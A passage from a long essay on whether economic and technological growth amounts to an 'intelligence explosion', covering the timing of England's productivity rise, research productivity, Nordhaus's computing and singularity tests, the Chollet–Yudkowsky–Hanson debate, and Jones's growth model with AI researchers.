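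Growth before 1600 may also have been slightly above zero. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues cannot rule out a rate that low. Even if that rate is right, growth became about five times as fast after 1600.

Other economists have reached different results. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors found that British output per person grew slowly from 1270 onwards. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse's team finds that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. The team attributes part of the difference to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series.

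Their results also show that the link from income to population in Kremer's loop worked slowly. In England, doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. The link was weak at most, and in some versions of the model it is indistinguishable from zero.

### Steam, science or printing?

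Steam power came too late to start this growth. Thomas Newcomen built his first working engine in 1712, more than a century after productivity probably began to rise. But steam may explain much of the later acceleration. Before people burned coal on a large scale, they got much of their energy from land, as firewood and food for working animals. Coal-powered engines made output depend less on land. In the full model, 10% more land would have raised output by about 5% in 1760 but by only about 3% in 1860.

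If the model leaves out the easing of the land shortage, it estimates that productivity grew by 16% per decade after 1800. Including it lowers the estimate to 5%. Much of the apparent speedup in knowledge therefore came from escaping a shortage of land. Bouscasse and his co-authors acknowledge that economists could also count that escape as productivity growth, since it depended on engines that inventors had to develop. But relieving a shortage can raise growth for a long time without making the next invention any easier to find.

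The start date is also evidence against political reform as the original cause. Many economists credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave England's Parliament more power over the Crown and made property more secure. But in the simple model, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It then grew by 4.5% per decade from 1680 to 1810, only slightly faster than the 4.2% per decade of the previous forty years.

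The same figures show no jump after the founding of the Royal Society in 1660 or the publication of Newton's *Principia* in 1687. Organised science may have helped to sustain growth, but it probably did not start it. Historians such as Joel Mokyr stress an earlier cultural change, the belief that people could improve their lives through science and reason. This explanation fits a start around 1600 reasonably well, though it is hard to say exactly when this belief became common enough to matter.

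Printing is a more plausible cause than steam, because it came first. Book prices had fallen far by 1600, and literacy rose in England during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. But much else changed at about the same time. Henry VIII had seized the monasteries' land and sold much of it, and skilled refugees were arriving to escape religious persecution on the continent. Overseas trade was growing rapidly, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Any of these changes could have raised productivity, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much printing contributed.

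### Why did growth stop speeding up?

World economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960. A likely reason is that the demographic transition broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. As societies became richer, parents chose to have fewer children, partly because raising and educating each child cost more. Extra output then went mainly into higher incomes and into machines that could do manual work but could not invent better technology.

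The old pattern could not have lasted much longer in any case. On von Foerster's curve, population would have grown by about 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Without immigration, national populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year, even where women had seven or eight children each.

Women worldwide had about four children each in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* (2026). The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056 if present trends continue. They studied 236 countries and found falling birth rates in 219, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026).

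US output per person has kept growing by about 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling every 41 years. It grew by only 1.06% a year between 1790 and 1820, according to *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, so growth accelerated somewhat early on. Total output did not accelerate. It grew by 4.05% a year in those first thirty years and by 3.68% a year over the whole period from 1790 to 2012, because slower population growth more than offset the faster growth in incomes.

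### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Steady growth has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, each researcher is producing half as much growth as before.

The best-known example from Bloom and his co-authors is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 45 years, each researcher's productivity halved roughly every eleven years. Bloom and his co-authors found the same decline in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Clancy's *Innovation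 gets (mostly) harder* reviews further studies with similar results.

Research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep income growth constant, according to an account of the study by Tom Relihan of MIT Sloan. Research effort cannot keep doubling indefinitely if the extra effort has to come from people. Suppose one worker in a hundred does research and the workforce stays the same size. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, every worker will be a researcher after about 86 years.

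One objection is that nobody should have expected the effort per doubling to stay constant. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so chips were some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so it is not surprising that it took more people. Each researcher was adding far more density than before in absolute terms. But a constant growth rate requires equal percentage gains, and those did require more research effort over time.

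A second objection is that research produces as many ideas as ever, but businesses grow less from them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed patents at all US firms over 45 years and found that, on average, the same research spending came to produce more patents. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the average growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

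Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes evidence of this kind to markets, where innovative firms struggle to commercialise their inventions and win customers from older firms. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. A company may file five patents on an invention it would once have covered with one, so the count can rise even if researchers aren't discovering more.

### An ending or a pause?

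The slowdown since 1960 could mean that the explosion is over. On this reading, growth accelerated while population could still rise and people were escaping the limits of land, and neither can happen again in the same way. New ideas also became harder to find, and rich countries kept growing at a steady rate only by putting a larger share of their people into research.

The US figures suggest that growth would slow if research effort stopped increasing. If the research needed for each further percentage gain in income kept rising at the recent rate, growth would fall from 1.7% a year to half that in about 19 years. As growth kept slowing, incomes would take about 150 years to double instead of 41. Research effort need not stop increasing soon, because only a small share of the world's people do research, and poorer countries can still train many more. A shrinking world population would eventually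 make it difficult to keep research effort growing.

The other reading is that the explosion has paused. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that people also get better at finding them. Growth depends on which effect is stronger, and the long history of acceleration suggests that it has usually been people's improving ability to find ideas. The last fifty years would then be an exception. *Can growth continue* suggests that slower population growth may be the greatest threat to long-term growth, since progress needs more brains. Growth could start to accelerate again if extra output could be turned into extra researchers without people having more children, as AI might allow.

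Repairing that link might not be enough, though. At the US rate, research effort has to rise about ninefold every time income per person doubles to keep growth steady. Growth would speed up only if each doubling of income led to more than a ninefold increase in effort, or if new methods made research more productive. If Fort and her co-authors are right, extra researchers would produce more inventions, but firms would still have trouble turning them into growth.

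## Did computers start a new phase of growth?

Computers began to improve faster than any earlier product about fifteen years before world economic growth stopped accelerating. Anyone who dates the intelligence explosion to computing can cite enormous change in one industry, but has to explain why the rest of the economy did not speed up with it.

### Two trillion times faster than a clerk

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 calculating devices, from nineteenth-century machines to personal computers. On his scale, a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand and 80 seconds to multiply them has a computing power of one.

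Nordhaus measured the earliest machines by their speed of addition. He measured computers from the 1940s to the 1970s with a formula that also includes memory and the time needed to feed in data, and later ones with standard sets of test programs. Joining such different measures could let errors build up, so to check his index he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern computer. The result was within about 15% of the index's figure.

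Mechanical calculators were only a modest improvement on people. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that its adding machine made a clerk six times as fast. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. By one of Nordhaus's estimates, computing productivity grew around 3% a year before the 1940s, probably about as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

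The trend then changed abruptly, most likely in 1944, although the data are also consistent with the years on either side. The table shows how long computing power per dollar took to double, after adjusting for inflation.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than a century, if there was any improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
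| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

By 2006, computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion, or 73 trillion relative to wages. Nordhaus knew of no other good or service whose productivity had grown nearly as much. Electricity got 6% cheaper a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while computing power got 47% cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

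The doubling times in the table lengthen for forty years, drop sharply, then lengthen a little. Computing made one big jump in the 1940s and has since grown roughly exponentially, with large fluctuations. This doesn't look like hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times would shrink steadily.

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) measured total capacity instead of price. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's capacity for general-purpose computing grew by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28% a year, the amount of stored information by 23%, and broadcasting by 6%. Writing and print already stored and sent information, but computing, which grew fastest, was the one activity on the list that people had previously done almost entirely in their heads or on paper.

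Supercomputers kept up a similar pace from 2007 to 2016, when their speed grew by 82% a year, according to a later paper by Nordhaus. Individual chips may have been improving more slowly by then.

### Computers that help to design computers

Computing has an unusually direct feedback loop. A modern chip has far too many transistors for engineers to arrange by hand, so a program running on existing chips works out where each part should go and how to connect them. Software has a similar loop. Programmers use an existing compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions, to build a new one. Arranging circuits and compiling programs were so ordinary by 2000 that a standard speed test for computers included both.

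This loop could exist without accelerating progress. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to develop, and engineers spend six of those months waiting for computers. If computers become twice as fast, the wait falls to three months and the total to 21. Even infinitely fast computers would only reduce the total to 18 months, because people still have to choose the design and build the factory. In practice, doubling computer speed cuts the wait by less than half, since the next chip has more transistors to arrange and check. The industry may then need faster computers just to stay on its old schedule.

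The use of computers to design better computers cannot have caused the jump in the 1940s, because engineers had no electronic computers to help them design the first ones. Nordhaus attributes that jump to a cluster of inventions around the start of the war, including vacuum tubes and the idea of storing a program in the machine's memory. This feedback is more plausible as an explanation for the second speed-up, around 1985, because chip designers were relying on software by then. But that speed-up followed the slowest decade since the war, so part of it may have been a recovery. Each doubling of chip density also came to need many more researchers, so better tools did not fully make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

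Engelbart set out to strengthen the loop deliberately. His report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), proposes a research programme on how computers could help people think. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defines the aim as making people better at approaching a complex problem, understanding it and finding solutions. Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. His researchers would need to write a lot of software, so any tool that helped programmers would also help them build the next tool. *Augmenting Human Intellect* calls this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

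Three years before Good published his best-known paper on ultraintelligent machines, Engelbart described an intelligence explosion driven by people and machines together. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse and developed early forms of linked text and shared editing. These inventions spread around the world and made computers much easier to use, but they don't show that each round of tools made the next arrive sooner.

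Computing passes the existence test more clearly than printing, because each round's products are essential to making the next. Before modern AI, it fails the autonomy test, because engineers decided what to build and judged whether it worked. Even within the industry, it only partly passes the acceleration test, because its growth rate rose and stayed higher, but feedback cannot explain the original rise.

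### Why a fast-growing industry can leave the economy unchanged

Computing had the most rapid technical progress in history, but for decades its effect on national growth figures was almost too small to see. An industry's effect on total growth depends on its size as well as how fast it improves. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If capital accounts for a third of output and all this equipment becomes twice as productive every year and a half, it would add about 0.015 percentage points to annual economic growth at the 1945 share and about 0.35 points at the 2000 share.

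Extra computing also became less valuable as it became cheaper. In the middle of the twentieth century, American workers had about as much computing power for each hour they worked as one person calculating by hand. By 2005 they had about a trillion times as much, while output per hour had only roughly tripled. People use expensive computing for their most important problems, but when it is nearly free they also use it for minor tasks, such as animating a menu.

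*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* shows the same contrast for chips. The first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, but US productivity grew around a hundred times more slowly.

US productivity growth was fast after the Second World War and slowed considerably after about 1973, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes. The slowdown lasted about two decades, while businesses were buying computers in large numbers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

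The small size of the computer industry explains part of the paradox. Businesses also needed time to reorganise their work around computers, as they had with steam and electricity. Until they did, a company that bought computers but kept all its paper forms paid for both systems.

The delay seemed to end in the mid-1990s. Growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year to about 3% between 1995 and 2004, and many economists credited computers and the internet with much of the increase. Nine years at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, a large and lasting gain. But growth then fell back to roughly its earlier rate, so the revival fails the acceleration test.

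Britain's later slowdown shows how much can depend on one fast-growing sector. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites Coyle and Mei's finding that productivity growth in the information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019. The sector was still the fastest-growing in the country but was one of the biggest contributors to the national slowdown. When a sector's growth falls from 8% to 4%, total growth falls four times as much as when a sector of the same size slows from 1% to zero.

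### When could computing take over the economy?

A fast-growing input can eventually dominate the economy if it can replace the slower-growing ones. Nordhaus (2017) worked out the conditions for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If businesses respond by using more than twice as much computing per worker, computing's share of their costs rises, and the elasticity is above one. If they use less than twice as much, its share falls, and the elasticity is below one.

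When the elasticity is below one, the inputs that improve slowly hold back growth. A building firm with free computing can plan a house at no cost, but it still has to pay for bricks and bricklayers, which account for nearly all its spending. Further progress in computing makes little difference. When the elasticity is above one, spending shifts towards the input that improves fastest, and total growth speeds up. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft. Output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes unlimited when a drone needs no pilot.

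In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth is modest for decades and goes off the top of his graph after about 70 years. By then, information capital is producing nearly all the output, including more information capital, and output grows at a rate of:

growth rate = h + b × e^(h × t)

Here *h* is the 10% annual improvement, *t* is time in years, and *b* depends on how much people save and how productive capital is. The second part of the growth rate doubles about every seven years. Growth is therefore superexponential, but output is finite at every date, as in some of Ord's examples. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a growth rate that rises without limit. For practical purposes, he says it arrives when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

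Economic growth might also speed up if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. Nordhaus checked this with US spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Six tests and an update

Nordhaus used his model to derive six signs of an approaching singularity, and concluded that the singularity "is not near". Since he published the article in 2021, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has begun to track three of the signs every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The table gives Nordhaus's results from the 2017 version of his article, which used US data up to about 2015, and Stanford's ratings from July 2026.

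| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses can easily replace labour with capital (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one | Left out: hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive, but a century away from the level that matters | Strong evidence |
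| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Left out: could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for now: no regular figures |

The last sign would be an unexplained rise in productivity outside the technology industries, and Nordhaus found no broad one. His finding is evidence against a common defence of computing, that official statistics miss its benefits. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was rising quickly in Silicon Valley but that statisticians did not know how to measure it. Nordhaus agreed that official figures underestimate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if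 information technology were much better than the statistics suggest, businesses that used it elsewhere would seem to become more productive for no visible reason.

The details weaken the two positive results. Capital's share of income rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000. At that pace, it would not pass 80%, the level at which rapid growth becomes obvious in the simulation, until around 2100. Nordhaus admitted that economists did not understand the rise, and that housing and measurement errors may explain part of it. Most of the growth in information capital came from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen.

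His dates are also weak forecasts because they extend recent trends in a straight line. In his model, capital's share rises faster as growth speeds up, so if the model were right, a straight line would give a date that is too late.

Stanford's tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. For each, the researchers use data from before 2020 to simulate the values they would expect if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

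Both strong results come from trends that began long before recent AI. The researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can reach the highest category. They chose this deliberately, since a transformation might consist of old trends that continue for long enough, but it means that a strong rating does not show that anything has sped up. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, the most relevant indicators for the acceleration test, were all neutral. In June, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still rated interest rates as neutral too, the economist Phil Trammell said there was little sign of rapid automation in economy-wide data.

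Stanford's reason for leaving out the fourth sign also weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. He expected capital to grow faster than output, and it didn't. But the ratio of capital to output could fall during an explosion if machines become much more productive.

Other critics object to the model itself. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that the model's growth accelerates even though its rate of innovation never changes, and that it is one of many possible models of a singularity. Participants in an online discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?* add that Nordhaus used little data, all of it short-term, and made strong assumptions about technology. One of them nevertheless thinks the slow growth of recent decades should delay an explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, because periods of acceleration tend to cluster.

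These objections limit what we can infer from the tests about the future. They are a weaker defense of the claim that computing already started a new phase of growth, because that claim is about output since the 1940s.

### Are transistors the next growth mode?

In December 2026 the newsletter writer Tomás Pueyo extended Hanson's list of growth modes to the present. He adds transistors, which he thinks doubled intelligence every two years from the 1950s, and AI, where the cost of a given task now halves every 100 days. He projects that intelligence will be doubling every hour by mid-2029 and that its growth will become infinite nine hours later.

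The quantity that doubles changes during Pueyo's series, from the length of DNA to brain size, the number of people, the size of the economy, computing and then the price of AI. A writer who switches to a faster-growing quantity at each step will always find acceleration. Someone in 1850 could have done the same by switching from world output to the number of scientific journals.

A better argument that transistors mark a new phase of growth draws on Hanson's own modes. A new mode starts small, so computing might have been growing at the rate of the next economy for decades without visibly affecting the present one. But in Hanson's model the new part of the economy has to grow in value, and transistor counts don't measure value. If computing had been worth a thousandth of world output in 1945 and had doubled in value every two years, while everything else doubled every 18, it would have overtaken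 the rest of the economy by about 1967. World output would soon have been growing by around 40% a year.

The share of US capital made up of computers, software and office equipment doubled only about every 12 years between 1945 and 2000. The quantity of computing grew very fast, but its price fell almost as fast, so computing's share of the economy grew slowly.

Transistors would count as a new mode of growth only if the doubling time of world output fell well below its recent 19 years and stayed there. Computing would also have to account for a rapidly growing share of spending, or replace enough labour to speed up production in other industries. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a change with an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and labour's share of income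 falls from 60% to 45%. If that growth rate lasted, output would double in about five years, a change that would be obvious without a statistical test. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, a smaller boost than US productivity received between 1995 and 2004 and then lost.

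## If civilisation already improves its own thinking, is AI different in kind?

Computers helped design better computers for decades without permanently speeding up the economy. Some critics of the intelligence explosion expect much the same of AI. They accept that intelligence can improve the means of producing more intelligence, but say civilisation has always worked this way and better machines will only continue the process.

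### Chollet and Chiang

The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that no intelligence is fully general. Human intelligence is specialised for human life, just as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus. He also thinks that a mind can achieve little without a suitable environment. A gifted child 10,000 years ago would have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges. He concludes that most human intelligence lies in culture and tools, outside any single brain. He adds that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world, and that nobody could build an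 advanced AI alone. Chollet infers that a superhuman AI could not build a better one alone either, and would be just another contributor to civilisation.

"The recursive loop has been in action for a long time," he writes, and better brains will not change its nature. His other examples of such loops include robots that make better robots and empires that use their armies to conquer more land. Each runs into bottlenecks, so progress is roughly linear. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period. As knowledge grows, researchers have to train for longer, and each masters a narrower field.

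The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly argued in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. No mind we know of has made itself smarter, but societies build tools for thinking, such as numerals and literacy. A clerk who learns Arabic numerals can multiply 48 by 27 on paper in a few steps, which is much harder with Roman numerals. The clerk's brain is no better than before, and knowing the numerals does not enable the clerk to invent something better. Other people do that, often centuries later. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries mostly accepts Chiang's claim.

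Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that engineers already rely on programs with superhuman abilities, and that these programs have brought continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

Tyler, like Evans and his co-authors, describes much the same history and calls it an intelligence explosion. Chollet and Chiang use that history to argue that no explosion is coming. Their argument depends on AI systems having the same limits as individual people, who cannot copy themselves, read their own code or add to their brains.

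### Would the same argument rule out people?

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that several of Chollet's premises would also have ruled out human achievements. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings and on one another, as people do, yet people became far more capable. Nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that a related animal would walk on the Moon. The differences between people are a similarly poor guide to what machines could do, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's.

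Chollet supports his first premise with a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems come from worlds without any patterns, and that in our world some methods are clearly more general than others. For example, a rule for predicting coin tosses that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A rule that learns from earlier tosses does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and much better on most others.

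Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have rediscovered it all. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. This refutes the idea that only a civilisation can accumulate so much skill. But the program could play as many games as its computers allowed, and the rules always determined who had won. A researcher who tests a new drug has to wait for the result, so the example is weaker evidence of how fast a machine could improve at research.

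Yudkowsky and Chollet agree more than they seem to about the record of progress. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of world output, but he broadly accepts that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, which he blames on bureaucracy. They disagree more sharply about brains, which Chollet says were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that they would make progress about 50 times faster.

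### A brain that stayed the same

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats AI as something new mainly because all the technology in recorded history came from brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres with the same basic parts. Farmers, printers and chip designers used their discoveries to make better tools and train more people, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how those neurons worked. History therefore shows how fast tools improve when the thinkers making them do not change, but it contains no example of a thinker that improves itself.

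Yudkowsky illustrates this with a speed explosion in computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers take over the work. Each doubling would take half as long as the last, so an infinite series of doublings would fit into 36 months. He does not believe these figures, which leave out physical limits and the growing difficulty of the work. He thinks they show only the direction of the change, which is that faster engineers should improve chips more quickly than slower ones did.

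The Lucas critique in economics describes the mistake he has in mind. Unemployment used to fall when inflation rose, so the US central bank stopped restraining inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment. Employers and workers then came to expect inflation, and the old pattern shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern may fail once people change the conditions that produced it. Replacing the engineers would be a change of that kind.

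A feedback loop can also become much faster without any change in how it works. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. A small share of the neutrons were released late, so the total doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same average, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. That reaction would have had the same gain per generation but run about 1,200 times faster, because each generation would have been shorter. Culture and AI could differ in the same way.

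The evidence that better thinkers would bring large returns is weaker. Yudkowsky notes that human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and that evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step towards modern humans. This suggests that improving brains did not become drastically harder, at least for natural selection. But engineers work differently from natural selection, and the fossil record gives no precise measure of intelligence.

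He also argues that adding people is a poor substitute for improving them. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who voted online on each move, with advice from four strong players. This counts against the view that larger groups are always more intelligent. But voting on each move is a crude way to combine ideas compared with the methods scientists use.

### Hanson's answer

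Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on a shared blog in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky described the brain as a "protected" level because discoveries led to more discoveries without changing the brain that made them. He said that a few inventions, such as writing and science, had improved thinking itself a little, and that everything went faster after such changes.

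Hanson checked this against history. If improvements in thinking matter most, growth should have sped up most when human culture arrived, and next most with writing and science. In his growth modes, it sped up about as much with farming and industry as with the first humans. Writing cannot plausibly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Hanson again credited networks of specialists with the rise of industry.

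Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his remarks, and that farming had led to cities and cities to writing. Hanson then asked why a future improvement in thinking should speed up growth if past ones had not. Yudkowsky can reply that writing barely changed the brain, whereas AI developers can redesign the whole thinker. If that is right, history is not evidence for or against his theory.

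Hanson's own explanation of growth starts with Engelbart, whose laboratory built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. If a small team could race ahead by improving its own tools, this one should have done so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks useful tools require thousands of small insights, most of which come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly describes most innovation as many little improvements with an occasional bigger one.

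The same view makes him suspicious of simple growth equations. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, each with diminishing returns, and the total usually grows exponentially. A model that includes only two of them can easily produce a curve that goes to infinity.

Hanson does expect a large acceleration, in line with his growth modes. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could leave all the others behind, which Yudkowsky thought could happen within weeks. Hanson expected developers to share standards and copy one another, so the whole industry would advance together.

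Yudkowsky acknowledges precedents both for one group pulling far ahead and for improvements spreading to others. Early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to other apes. But knowledge spreads between countries, which helps to explain why China's economy was growing by about 8% a year when Australia's was growing by 3%. How far ahead one AI developer can get therefore depends on how quickly others can copy its improvements.

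They also disagreed about what an AI would need. Hanson expected it to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into its design to matter more. Large language models, which learn from an enormous record of human writing, fit Hanson's view better, but AlphaGo Zero fits Yudkowsky's.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Economists can turn part of this argument into a comparison of two numbers. In a model that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, technology, *A*, improves at this rate:

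dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology improves. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth.

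Chollet may be right that progress was steady in the past, because growing numbers of researchers roughly made up for ideas becoming harder to find. That balance depends on how many researchers people can train, a limit that AI could change.

Suppose that the researchers are programs, and that their number rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives:

dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

Ord starts from this equation, with *r* equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, *r* is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, percentage growth slows even though the programs keep improving and multiplying.

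The figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply that β is smaller than λ for chips but larger for the US economy. The ratios follow from the fact that growth stays steady when *L*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, while the research needed for each doubling has risen 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so β is about a sixth of λ. In the US economy, research effort has to rise about ninefold, or a little over three doublings, each time income per person doubles, so β is about three times λ.

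The table shows how long four successive doublings of *A* would take in each case if λ is 1. The first doubling takes two years in every case, to make the patterns easier to compare.

| Who does the research | Ideas get harder to find as in chips (β = 0.17) | Ideas get harder to find as in the US economy (β = 3.15) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 2, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8 years | 2, 18, 158 and 1,400 years |
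| Programs whose number rises with *A* | 2, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 years | 2, 9, 39 and 175 years |

AI researchers help in both columns but cause an explosion only in the first. The chip figures also support Yudkowsky's example. Allowing for the growing difficulty of chip design lengthens his series from 36 months to about 41. If λ is only 0.5, it takes about six years, which is still an explosion. In the second column, Chollet's conclusion holds even though machines do all the research.

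AI research need not resemble either case, and economists have begun to estimate the two exponents for it directly.

### Computing power, experiments and people

The equation assumes that better technology immediately supplies more researchers. For chips this is wrong, because a better design adds no researchers until a factory has made the chips. Yudkowsky therefore expects a fast explosion to begin with software. If a new version of a program needs half the computing power to do the same work, the same machines can run twice as many copies. With a fixed stock of chips, the loop can continue only as long as researchers keep finding such savings. Running more copies also leaves less computing time for their experiments.

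Experiments may slow the loop further. Yudkowsky guesses that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would make progress 50 times faster. If researchers kept running the same experiments one after another, this would be possible only if they now spend no more than about 2% of their time waiting for experiments. If they spend 20%, progress could become only about five times faster. Yudkowsky expects faster researchers to choose smaller and quicker experiments, which would raise the limit, but he does not say how much they would learn from them.

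People may also remain necessary for some of the work. Foresight Institute's *the software of civilization* treats a machine that matches a human researcher as one more researcher, so progress speeds up significantly only when there are as many machines as people. In a field with 1,000 researchers, the first such machine adds 0.1% to the workforce. On this account the loop begins gradually, although the number of machines could then grow very quickly.

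The work left to people limits the gain from AI, as it does when faster computers are used in chip design. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of the work and finish it instantly. The people can all move to the remaining tenth, so research becomes ten times faster and then stops accelerating. If people are needed for only a hundredth of the work, research can become at most a hundred times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, so a claim that AI does "most" research is weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

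### Which disagreements are about facts?

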